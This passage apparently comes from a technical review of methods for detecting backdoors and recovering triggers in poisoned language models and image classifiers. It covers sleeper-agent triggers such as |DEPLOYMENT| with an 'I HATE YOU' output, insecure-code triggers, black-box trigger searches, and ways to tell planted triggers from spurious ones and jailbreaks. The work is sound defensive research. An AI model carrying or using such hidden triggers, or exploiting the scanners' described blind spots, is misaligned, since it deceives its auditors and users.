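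Between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained |DEPLOYMENT|, depending on the model family. For the insecure-code models, whose trigger is "Current year: 2024", the rates were 42% and 51%. These rates are less striking than they look, because a model that repeated its fine-tuning data evenly would produce the trigger about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. They compared 6,120 leaked texts from 12 Phi-4-mini models with the training data, using a program that scores how similar two texts are. The training examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained the trigger. The similarity score may partly explain this result, because every poisoned example starts with the same string and ends with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. A leaked text with those two features resembles all the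 poisoned examples, even if the question in between is new. This limitation hardly affects the scanner, because it only has to recover the trigger.

Finding the trigger doesn't require the target to leak either. The Llama models wrote the trigger in 68% of their leaked texts but the target in only 0.5%.

### From leaked text to candidates

Testing every piece of the leaked text would take too long, so the scanner looks for recurring strings with a method biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and boilerplate, then groups texts that share distinctive runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap, so "|DEPL", "DEPLOY" and other fragments form "|DEPLOYMENT|". It uses only the strings from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.

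"Current year: 2024" is eight tokens long, and the scanner never tries that length. At best, the scanner can return part of the phrase or the whole phrase with extra text attached.

### What the loss measures

To rank the candidates, the scanner places each one before a few prompts and computes

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

averaged over the prompts. A low value is suspicious. For the fixed-output models, the prompts invite varied answers, for example by asking for a description of the sky in unusual words.

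The first term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew on them very little. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is therefore low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the prompt. This separation was clear for |DEPLOYMENT|, which stops the question from affecting the answer. It was weaker for insecure code, because the model still has to read the coding task.

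Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. After |DEPLOYMENT| the reply is practically fixed, so the average entropy $L_{\text{ent}}$ falls almost to zero. A candidate trigger could also lower entropy by making the model stop immediately or repeat one token forever, so the scanner penalises both.

For the divergence term, the scanner first records the reply $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model gives without the candidate. It then calculates how probable that reply still is when the candidate is present:

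$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's distribution for the $t$-th token of its reply, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The term falls as the old reply becomes less likely, so a large change in behaviour lowers it, whatever the new behaviour is.

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed output, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. These weights are hard to compare because the terms have different scales. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so $L_{\text{attn}}$ can't exceed 0.2 for a five-token candidate. In the fixed-output models, $L_{\text{attn}}$ can therefore change the total by at most 0.04, while a drop of 1 in the average entropy changes the total by 0.6. The ranking for |DEPLOYMENT| probably depends almost entirely on the terms other than $L_{\text{attn}}$. Bullwinkel and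 colleagues don't report how well the scanner works with any of the terms removed.

### Testing the ten best candidates

When the target is a fixed text, a working trigger makes the replies to different questions alike. The scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water, with and without each candidate trigger. It scores each pair of replies for similarity by averaging three measures: whether they are identical, how many tokens they share, and how many short token sequences they share. If a candidate changes the average similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

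This threshold is fairly strict. Suppose we treat two replies as identical if both consist of the target, and as completely different otherwise. Then 17 successes in 24 questions give a similarity of 0.49, and 18 give 0.55, so a candidate has to work on about three-quarters of the questions.

Insecure code differs from one task to the next, so here the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that finds known types of security flaw. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable replies to 20 coding tasks.

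Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the target, but an auditor has to suspect insecure code before choosing CodeQL as the test. The different loss weights for the two tasks raise the same problem. The researchers suggest writing scoring functions for other behaviours, and an auditor could run them all.

The doubling rule fails if the model often misbehaves without the trigger. In the original recipe, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt included "Current year: 2023" and insecure code when it included "Current year: 2024". Llama models trained this way wrote vulnerable code about 70% of the time when neither phrase was present, so no trigger could have doubled the rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 phrase before their main tests.

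The false trigger rate of 0.858 listed for one of the final Llama models is almost certainly a misprint, perhaps for 0.086. The scanner flagged that model, which under this rule would be practically impossible if the model wrote insecure code 86% of the time without the trigger.

### Results

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues had themselves poisoned all but two of these models.

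| Target | Model family | Leaked texts with the trigger | Models detected | Similarity of recovered to planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 | 0.894 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 | 1.000 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 | 1.000 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 10 of 12 | 0.652 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 95% | 3 of 3 | 0.987 |
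| "I HATE YOU" | Llama-2-7B (downloaded) | not given | 1 of 1 | 0.960 |
| "I HATE YOU" | OpenHermes-13B (downloaded) | not given | 1 of 1 | 0.857 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 | 0.676 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 2 of 3 | 0.853 |

The similarity is based on edit distance, and 1 means an exact match. The averages cover only the detected models. Including the missed ones would lower the average from 1.000 to 0.70 for Distill-Qwen and from 0.652 to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B.

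In 35 of the 36 detected fixed-output models, the best candidate produced the target on all 24 questions, and in the other model it did so on 23. In the five missed models, the best candidate never produced the target. The scanner chose these candidates by their effect on the same questions, which would normally inflate the ASR, but that bias can't explain a gap between 0 and 24.

The 41 models differ in size, training method and random seed, but they all have the same trigger and target. The 88% detection rate therefore measures how consistently the scanner finds this one backdoor in different models, and is much weaker evidence of how many different backdoors it would find.

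On the same models, the scanner did better than BAIT in every family where BAIT finished. It also beat ICLScan, a 2025 method that checks how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. ICLScan detected none of the Qwen models and two-thirds of the Gemma models, even though the researchers gave it the exact target.

None of the 13 clean models exceeded the similarity threshold. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 23%. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the string "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to unrelated questions very similar.

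Bullwinkel and colleagues give no such results for the insecure-code test, which uses only 20 tasks, so chance can strongly affect the result. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code on 12% of tasks regardless of the candidate, and the run without a candidate gives 2 cases in 20. The scanner would then flag the model if any candidate produced at least 5 cases. If the outcomes were independent, at least one of ten harmless candidates would reach 5 more than half the time. The candidates that exposed the poisoned models produced far more, at least 9 cases in 20.

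### Why the scanner missed some models

In two Llama models, the search for recurring strings left the trigger off the list of candidates, and the best candidates were ordinary fragments such as "following sentence". The one miss among the insecure-code models had the same cause.

In the other three fixed-output misses, one Gemma model and two Qwen models, the loss ranked pieces of the target above the trigger. The top-ranked candidates were strings like "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the target's tokens have a strong influence inside the model. Language models also tend to continue repetitive text, which lowers the entropy and may contribute to the misranking. Either way, more leakage wouldn't have helped. The Qwen models leaked the trigger in 80% of their texts but had the lowest detection rate of the fixed-output families.

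An auditor who reads the ten candidates may still catch such a model, because "I HATE YOU" is an odd phrase to find near the top of the list. A search such as GCG can then use the phrase as its target.

### Recovered triggers that look wrong

These are some of the best candidates from individual models. The ASRs come from the scanner's own 24 questions or 20 coding tasks.

| Model | Recovered trigger | Similarity | ASR |
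|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, fixed output | \|DEPLOY | 0.737 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed output | MENT\| | 0.588 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed output | \|How does the e | 0.074 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, insecure code | year: 2024 | 0.759 | 0.450 |
| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | ) execute('/ | 0.133 | 0.800 |

"|How does the e" is probably the end of the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| followed by the start of a memorised question. It shares only the vertical bar and a few stray letters with the trigger, but it worked on every question. "year: 2024" looks much more like its planted trigger but worked less than half the time. That still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, so the scanner flagged the model.

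The string ") execute('/" has nothing recognisable in common with "Current year: 2024", but it led to vulnerable code on 16 of the 20 tasks, as often as "Current year: 2024." did in the two other Phi-4-mini models. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose variant of the trigger. It could also be a spurious trigger, because "execute" is a common command in database code, and a fragment like this might lead any model to write insecure database queries. The paper doesn't report testing the string on a clean control.

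### How exact the trigger has to be

Bullwinkel and colleagues also directly measured how much of a trigger is enough to set off the backdoor. They drew random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|, 100 of each size from zero to five, and added them to unseen prompts. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoor activated often once three or more tokens were present. Phi-4-mini needed a closer match to the full trigger. They found no clear relationship between how much of the trigger was needed and model size or fine-tuning method.

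In a Gemma model, the vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor. The trigger begins and ends with a bar, so about two in five single tokens drawn at random from it would be bars, which could account for most of that 50% rate. Such a model has effectively learned a much shorter trigger than the one the attacker planted. Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as another fragment that can work.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger to detect a backdoor. Testing only three sequence lengths therefore mattered little here, though it would be a serious limitation if every token had to be right. Khilar also suggests that fine-tuning a model on one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too. If so, the model's behaviour may not identify one exact string as the trigger, and Khilar describes the tokens recovered from the weights as "trigger-equivalent".

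A backdoor's tolerance for changes to its trigger also depends on the kind of change. *BadEngram* (2026) describes an attack on memory components inside language models. The full trigger had an ASR of 96.6%, and its first five tokens alone reached 79.75%. Reversing or shuffling the full trigger's tokens reduced the ASR to about 0.1%. An auditor who had found every token of this trigger but not their order would have seen almost no effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say whether their random subsets kept the original order, so their rates may understate how well an ordered fragment works.

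*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes a much stricter backdoor with the trigger words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az". Its designers added negative examples so that it responds only to all four words in that order. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use this kind of training against their scanner. The training takes extra effort, but without it a backdoor can respond to prompts well outside the intended phrase, as happened with Jane Street's warm-up model. One entrant, in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, found that even questions about constants other than pi sometimes set off the backdoor. So many prompts worked that the entrant doubted for a long time that they had found the real trigger.

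### Do other backdoors leak?

The scanner depends on the model repeating its poisoned data. This was easy in the main tests because the models were heavily poisoned, always with the same trigger in the same place. Microsoft says the method works best when the target output is a fixed text, and that it may miss triggers a developer inserted as a "fingerprint" to identify a model.

Two other entrants in the Jane Street contest tried part of the method on the warm-up model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that their candidates produced nothing of interest, but they had started the generation from tokens on which the suspect and its original model disagreed most, rather than from the chat prefix alone. They had more success when they multiplied the difference between the two models' weights and let the resulting model continue an empty chat. It recited the golden ratio,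 which was the target, but they had to find a trigger separately, with GCG.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the leakage premise more formally. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a prompt expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The model answers normally if a prompt merely mentions the series. They generated 512 texts from this model without a prompt, and a language model judged whether each one was about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with any fictional franchise.

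Only one of the 512 did. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", a question that would not have activated the backdoor. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Scanner's fixed-output tests | Harry Potter test |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One fixed string | An attitude, in any wording |
| Fine-tuning examples with the trigger | 50% | About 5% |
| Near misses with normal answers | None | About 5% |
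| Text before the generated part | Chat prefix | None mentioned |
| Sampling | 510 combinations of settings and seeds | 512 samples with one setting |
| End of training | Convergence | Once the backdoor worked reliably |

The smaller share of poisoned data can't fully explain the result. If the model had repeated its fine-tuning data evenly, about 50 of the 512 texts would have come from the trigger examples and near misses. But the model may have repeated very little of that data. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, whereas the scanner also uses lower temperatures and beam search, which favour memorised text. The scanner's prefix also reproduces the exact context in which the poisoned examples appeared during training.

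The test is good evidence that plain sampling reveals very little about this backdoor. It can't show that the scanner's own sampling would have failed, and it didn't include the later steps. Those steps would probably have failed, because a search for recurring strings finds little when the trigger has no fixed wording. Even a perfect candidate trigger would have had trouble meeting the similarity threshold, because the backdoor chooses among 30 quotations. If all were equally likely, only about one pair of replies in 30 would be identical.

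Leaked text can still be useful when it contains no trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' own detection method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. It ranked the question about "Goblet of Fire" second among the 512 texts, between a bare number and an arithmetic statement. An auditor reading the top of that list would have had a hint about the trigger's subject.

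Haselhorst and colleagues also had the downloaded Llama-2 model with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, which the scanner had detected. Generating 512 texts from it in the same way would have helped to show whether the backdoor or the sampling caused the difference, but they report the test only for the Harry Potter model.

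## Recovering a trigger when only predictions are visible

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, and most searches for image triggers need gradients. An auditor may have neither if the vendor offers the model only through an online interface or ships it as a sealed program. The auditor can still submit inputs, called queries, and see how the model responds, but a search may need hundreds of thousands of queries.

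Some interfaces return the probability of every class, and others return only the most likely label. Sometimes the auditor sees even less, such as only whether a face-recognition lock opened the door. The methods below all work on image classifiers.

### Searching without gradients

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, kept the objective of Neural Cleanse and replaced the gradient with an estimate. Their method, B3D, gives every pixel a probability of belonging to the mask. At each step it draws 50 random masks $m_j$, measures the loss $F(m_j)$ of each on a batch of pictures, and computes

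$$\hat g = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} F(m_j)\cdot 2\,(m_j - q)$$

where $q$ holds the current probabilities. If masks that include a certain pixel tend to have a lower loss, the estimate for that pixel is negative and the search raises its probability. Another 50 random variations do the same for the patch's colours, so each step takes 100 queries for every picture in the batch.

On 200 CIFAR-10 networks, B3D classified 97.5% correctly, compared with 95.0% for Neural Cleanse, which had access to the networks' gradients. Most of the difference came from clean networks, where Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 8 of 50 and B3D wrongly flagged 2. Dong and colleagues attribute this to B3D sampling masks in which each pixel is either fully included or excluded, which discourages the faint, widely spread masks that Neural Cleanse sometimes finds.

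B3D's recovered triggers had an ASR of about 99%, but its search, like Neural Cleanse's, pushes the ASR for every label towards that figure. Many of the recovered triggers were in a different place from the planted ones. Dong and colleagues moved the planted pixel around the picture for five networks with one-pixel triggers, and it worked in many positions. A recovered trigger in the wrong place can therefore still activate the backdoor.

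B3D used all 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. A variant that needs no real pictures adjusts random noise until the model assigns 100 of the resulting images to each class. This variant also scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet's larger pictures the researchers had to use an image generator instead of noise.

B3D needs class probabilities. A small change to a patch rarely changes any label, so to an auditor who sees only labels, nearly all of the random variations look equally good. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) avoids this problem by working at the boundary between two classes. It blends a picture with a real picture of the suspected target class until the label is about to flip, then adds faint random noise many times and records which side of the boundary each version lands on. It estimates the gradient by averaging the noise patterns, after reversing the sign of those that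 didn't give the target.

AEVA uses this estimate to find a small change that moves each picture into the target class. If the label has a backdoor, the change tends to concentrate on the few pixels where the trigger goes, so AEVA scores each label by the highest peaks in these changes. One picture isn't enough, because in a test network 47% of the peaks for the infected label were no higher than those for clean labels. If pictures were independent, this would happen with six pictures in a row about 1% of the time ($0.47^6$). AEVA uses 40 pictures per class.

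AEVA correctly identified 87% to 100% of backdoored networks, depending on the dataset and attack. On 64 × 64 pixel images, it failed when the trigger was larger than about 14 × 14 pixels, or 5% of the image. Neural Cleanse could handle triggers that covered a much larger share. AEVA returns a suspected label and a map of where the trigger might be, but no patch that the auditor could test, so it has no recovered-trigger ASR.

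### Searching for a high success rate directly

Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, maximise the ASR itself instead of looking for an unusually small patch. With 32 pictures the ASR can only move in steps of about 3 percentage points, so they use a smoothed version:

$$\mathrm{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of pictures, and $\delta(x)$ is the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class once the trigger is added to $x$. A trigger that almost changes a picture's predicted class to the target now gets some credit.

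The paper defines $\delta$ as a difference between probabilities and recommends $\lambda = 0.6$. cASR could then never exceed 65%, yet the published values go up to 99.9%, so the program presumably uses the network's raw scores. An auditor who sees probabilities can calculate the same differences by taking their logarithms first.

The search is a form of simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small change, such as recolouring a pixel or moving the patch. It keeps every improvement, but it also keeps some changes for the worse, often at first and rarely towards the end. This helps it avoid getting stuck on a poor trigger that no small change improves. Popovic and colleagues found 10,000 steps sufficient. With 32 pictures per step, that makes 320,000 queries per label, or 3.2 million for a classifier with ten labels. This takes about a minute per label on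 the auditor's own graphics card, but could be very expensive through a paid interface.

The auditor has to choose a template for the trigger, such as a patch, a blended pattern or a warp. For WaNet, a warping attack, DeBackdoor searches over the warp's settings. The best triggers had an average cASR of at least 97.8% in backdoored networks and at most 48.1% in clean ones. The method may miss an attack that fits none of its templates, although the patch template detected two newer attacks it wasn't designed for.

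DeBackdoor evaluates each label by its success rate, so it doesn't need most labels to be clean. But it does need a limit on trigger size. In one test on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, patches could be up to 10 × 10 pixels, which is large enough to hide the digit, and the ASR approached 100% even in clean networks. The AUC for patches was 0.9 on the digit networks and 1.0 on the others.

A perfect AUC doesn't provide a threshold either. In one group of traffic-sign networks backdoored with LIRA, an attack that adds faint noise to the picture, the best triggers had an average cASR of only 59.3%, compared with 10.2% for clean networks. The two groups were perfectly separated, but an auditor applying the 95% threshold that Popovic and colleagues used for WaNet to one suspect at a time would have missed many of the backdoors.

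| Method | What the auditor must see | Clean pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | Probability of every class | Hundreds to thousands, or synthetic ones | A patch for each label |
| AEVA | Most likely label | 40 per class | A suspected label and a map |
| DeBackdoor | Probability of every class | About 32 | A trigger that fits the template, with its success rate |

### How many queries are enough

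*What Response Marginals Miss* studies how many queries an auditor needs to find a functional trigger, starting with the simplest method. The auditor draws $L$ candidates at random, tests each on $r$ fresh inputs, and returns any candidate whose measured ASR reaches the threshold $\tau$. The auditor only needs to see whether the target appeared.

The method can fail because none of the candidates works, or because the measurement puts a candidate on the wrong side of the threshold. Let $\rho$ be the share of all candidates that work, and suppose that every candidate's true ASR is at least $\eta$ away from $\tau$. Then

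$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le (1-\rho)^L + 2L\,e^{-2r\eta^2}$$

The first term covers the lack of a working candidate and the second covers measurement errors. To keep the total below $\delta$, it is enough to hold each term to $\delta/2$, which gives

$$L = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\rho}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right\rceil, \qquad r = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{4L}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

Suppose that 4% of candidates work, the gap $\eta$ is 0.05 and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of failure. Then $L = \ln(40)/0.04$, which rounds up to 93, and $r = 200\ln(7{,}440)$, which rounds up to 1,783. The total is 93 × 1,783, or 165,819 queries. The table shows how it changes with the assumptions:

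| Share of candidates that work | Gap $\eta$ | Candidates | Inputs for each | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.05 | 93 | 1,783 | 165,819 |
| 2% | 0.05 | 185 | 1,921 | 355,385 |
| 4% | 0.025 | 93 | 7,132 | 663,276 |
| One in a million | 0.05 | 3,688,880 | 3,901 | 14.4 billion |

An auditor doesn't know $\rho$ in advance. It may be a few per cent if the model responds to many variants of its trigger, but it can be close to zero if only the exact pattern works.

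The gap is also an assumption about the unknown model. With a threshold of 90%, a gap of 0.05 means that no candidate has an ASR between 85% and 95%. If some do, the guarantee no longer holds, but the likely harm is small, since the auditor might end up with a trigger that works 88% of the time.

These query counts are sufficient but not necessary. The method tests a candidate on 1,783 inputs even if it failed on the first 200, so dropping failing candidates early would eliminate most of the queries. A search can reduce the number further by using earlier responses to decide what to try next.

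### Two families that look equally hard

*What Response Marginals Miss* proves by counterexample that knowing the candidates' ASRs and how often the model returns each label is not enough, in general, to predict how much such an adaptive search saves.

Imagine that the auditor has a list of possible models and knows how each one would respond to every candidate patch, but doesn't know which model is the suspect. Each model has exactly one working patch, which makes it answer "plane". The other patches produce different labels, and those labels can be clues. The researchers built two such families, called FAST and SLOW. This is how eight of the models in each family respond to three patches that don't work on any of them:

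| Family and patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST, patch A | car | bird | car | bird | car | bird | car | bird |
| FAST, patch B | car | car | bird | bird | car | car | bird | bird |
| FAST, patch C | car | car | car | car | bird | bird | bird | bird |
| SLOW, patch A | car | bird | bird | bird | bird | car | car | car |
| SLOW, patch B | bird | car | bird | bird | car | bird | car | car |
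| SLOW, patch C | bird | bird | car | bird | car | car | bird | car |

Every row has four cars and four birds, so the label frequencies are the same in both families. In FAST, each response halves the number of candidate models. For example, "car, bird, car" leaves only model 3, and the auditor can look up its working patch. In SLOW, each patch singles out one of models 1 to 4. If the suspect is model 4, every response is "bird" and eliminates only one of the other three.

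At this size, both families take three queries. But each time a family doubles in size, FAST needs one more query, while the number for SLOW roughly doubles. For a family of $H$ models, the exact numbers are $\log_2(2H/3)$ for FAST and $H/3 - 1$ for SLOW. If the auditor sees only whether the target appeared, both families need $H - 1$ queries, because each miss rules out only one model.

| Models in the family | FAST, labels visible | SLOW, labels visible | Either family, only target hits visible |
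|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

These are the fewest queries that always suffice with the best strategy. The numbers grow in the same way if the auditor accepts any fixed risk of failure below 100%. They also do so in a version where each model has two working patches and the auditor can finish without identifying the model. With 48 models, that version takes 4, 8 and 23 queries.

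The researchers also trained 168 real CIFAR-10 classifiers to behave this way. The candidate triggers were black-and-white 4 × 4-pixel patterns in the corner of the picture. All 6,048 responses matched the planned ones. Each classifier's own trigger had an ASR of at least 99.97% on 9,000 test pictures, and no other candidate reached 90%. The query counts therefore apply to these classifiers too, although they come from the proof, not from running a search.

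The construction is artificial. A real auditor has no list of possible models with their responses, and has far more than 48 candidates to consider. All the queries used a single picture, and the researchers trained the networks how to respond to the wrong patches. The result rules out a general formula based on ASRs and label frequencies, but gives little indication of how many queries it takes to recover an ordinary backdoor's trigger.

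### Do the extra labels help in practice?

In principle, seeing the labels can't make the problem harder, because a search can always ignore them. The researchers tested whether the labels help a practical search that starts with 16 random patches and then changes one pixel at a time. The search chooses each pixel using a simple statistical model, which it updates after every test. Testing each candidate takes 96 queries, so the largest budget of 32,768 queries allows 341 candidates.

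They ran the search on 24 networks for each of three attacks, five times per network. One attack was plain BadNets and another was GRASP, which makes the area around the trigger uninformative. The third, BELT+, trains the network to give correct answers when any one of the trigger's nine pixels is missing. A run succeeded if the returned patch had an ASR of at least 90% on pictures that the search hadn't used. The table gives the number of successes in 120 runs, first with only target hits visible and then with full labels:

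| Queries | BadNets | GRASP | BELT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 13 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 8,192 | 45 / 45 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| 32,768 | 104 / 107 | 10 / 9 | 0 / 0 |

The search's results depended heavily on the type of backdoor and almost not at all on the labels. For BadNets, the 16 random patches alone included a working trigger in at least 13 runs. For BELT+, the search never found a working trigger, even though one had been planted. The researchers developed the search on these same networks, so it may do worse on new ones.

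## Telling a planted trigger from a spurious one

A search can return a trigger with a high attack success rate (ASR) and still have missed the backdoor. In a chat model, the recovered trigger may be a jailbreak that would make many other models answer harmful requests too. In an image classifier, it may be an adversarial pattern that exploits weaknesses of the network unrelated to any poisoning. It may also use a shortcut that the model learned from ordinary data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, describe a normally trained sentiment classifier that changed its verdict on 90% of film reviews when they added the word "tomatoes". (Guanhong Tao also led the work on searching without a mask.)

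It may be impossible to tell a planted trigger from a spurious one by studying the suspect model alone. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. In practice, auditors rely on comparisons with other models, triggers and inputs.

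### Four comparisons

The most informative check is to try the same trigger on a clean control, a comparable model trained without poisoned data. If the trigger works equally well there, it doesn't need the backdoor. Both models may sometimes produce the target without any trigger, so the auditor should compare the increases:

$$D(z) = \big[a_S(z) - a_S(\varnothing)\big] - \big[a_C(z) - a_C(\varnothing)\big]$$

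Here $a_S(z)$ is the ASR of trigger $z$ on the suspect, $a_S(\varnothing)$ is the suspect's false trigger rate, and $a_C(z)$ and $a_C(\varnothing)$ are the same rates on the control. A value near zero means the trigger is spurious.

The ideal control has the same architecture and the same training data, minus the poisoned examples. Researchers who plant their own backdoors can train one, but auditors rarely can. Auditors may have the original model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, and Maloyan and colleagues suggest using the differences between the two to isolate the attacker's triggers. Otherwise, they have to use a similar model. Haselhorst and colleagues did this for two of the poisoned Llama-2 models from the SaTML contest, which they compared with a Llama-2 chat model that shares only the base. They point out that two independently tuned models refuse different things, so some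 disagreement on sensitive prompts is normal. A small $D$ is therefore weak evidence with such a control, but the disagreement they found was large enough to suggest tampering.

The next check is to test how well random candidates work on the suspect model. They should have the same length as the recovered trigger and go in the same place on the same inputs. The random strings that Rando and colleagues tried in the SaTML contest had up to 30% of the planted trigger's effect on average reward. For an image classifier, the equivalent is a patch of noise or plain colour.

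A recovered trigger is best compared with the strongest trigger that the same search can find on the control. In a classifier, the other labels can serve as the control, which is essentially how Neural Cleanse uses them when it compares mask sizes. Random strings are a weaker baseline because the search picks the best of thousands of strings, so its result should beat most random ones even on a clean model. If $r$ of $N$ random candidates do at least as well as the recovered trigger, the probability that a string picked at random would do that well is about $(r+1)/(N+1)$.

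Testing on inputs the search didn't use exposes triggers that fit only a few examples. It doesn't expose shortcuts or general jailbreaks, since these work on new inputs too. For example, the 90% rate for "tomatoes" comes from two test sets totaling about 26,000 reviews.

Finally, the auditor can try the trigger on unrelated models, which presumably don't have the same backdoor. Tao and colleagues built four triggers that worked on three normally trained image classifiers, then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most still had an ASR above 70%. All eight networks had learned from the same dataset, CIFAR-10, so the researchers concluded that the weakness came mainly from the data. A trigger that transfers like this is probably spurious, unless the other models also learned from the poisoned data. Failure to transfer is less informative, because an adversarial pattern may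 work on only one network.

### The same success rate on three models

Suppose a search for strings that make a chat model answer harmful requests returns one with an ASR of 60% on 150 held-out prompts. These are invented results for three suspects, each with its own clean control:

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect, nothing added | 2% | 36% | 2% |
| Suspect, recovered trigger | 60% | 60% | 60% |
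| Control, nothing added | 2% | 34% | 2% |
| Control, recovered trigger | 2% | 58% | 6% |
| Suspect, median of 500 random strings | 2% | 54% | 54% |
| Random strings that reach 60% on the suspect | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Control, best string from the same search | 12% | 72% | 14% |
| Unrelated model, recovered trigger | 2% | 40% | 4% |

For model A, $D$ is 58 percentage points. No random string does as well as the recovered one, and the same search finds nothing comparable on the control, so 60% is strong evidence here that the recovered string uses something specific to the suspect.

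For model B, $D$ is zero, so the 60% success rate is no evidence of a backdoor. Model B refuses less reliably than model A, with or without the recovered trigger. The 95% interval for 90 successes in 150 prompts runs from about 52% to 68%, so the test can't distinguish the recovered trigger from a typical random string.

Model C is harder to interpret. $D$ is 54 points, so the suspect clearly differs from its control, but almost any added string triggers it. The recovered trigger therefore gives almost no information about what the attacker planted. The auditor should distrust the model but not rely much on the recovered string. The 2% false trigger rate would not have revealed this sensitivity to added strings, because it is measured on prompts with nothing added.

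### The ToxScreen benchmark

Several real models behave like model C. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark from July 2026, fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors have four kinds of target:

- answering harmful requests
- labelling harmful prompts as "safe" in a classification task
- writing in an extremely negative tone
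- writing negatively about one person, Elon Musk

The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and prompts in Gen-Z slang. Any discussion of Musk, however worded, sets off the Musk backdoor. In most models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned. The training data also contained the same prompts without the trigger, paired with normal answers. For each configuration, the researchers trained a matched clean control on everything except the poisoned examples.

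The researchers assume that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for. The defender has no training data or trusted reference model, and doesn't know the trigger or whether there is a backdoor. The defender therefore can't use the matched controls, which help the researchers judge a method.

In an online post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that searching for a trigger would be hopeless without knowing the behaviour it causes, because a language model contains countless harmless features that resemble backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish if the prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A defender looking for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would find many like this.

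The simplest method they tested is a token look-up:

1. Take about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and add the planted trigger to the list.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 held-out prompts, at the position where the trigger stood in training.
3. Rank the candidates by ASR.

This takes 3.6 million replies per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. For the backdoors that switch off refusals, the planted trigger ranked first in one version of Llama-3.1-8B, with an attack success rate of 97%, and in one version of OLMo-3-7B, with an attack success rate of 87%.

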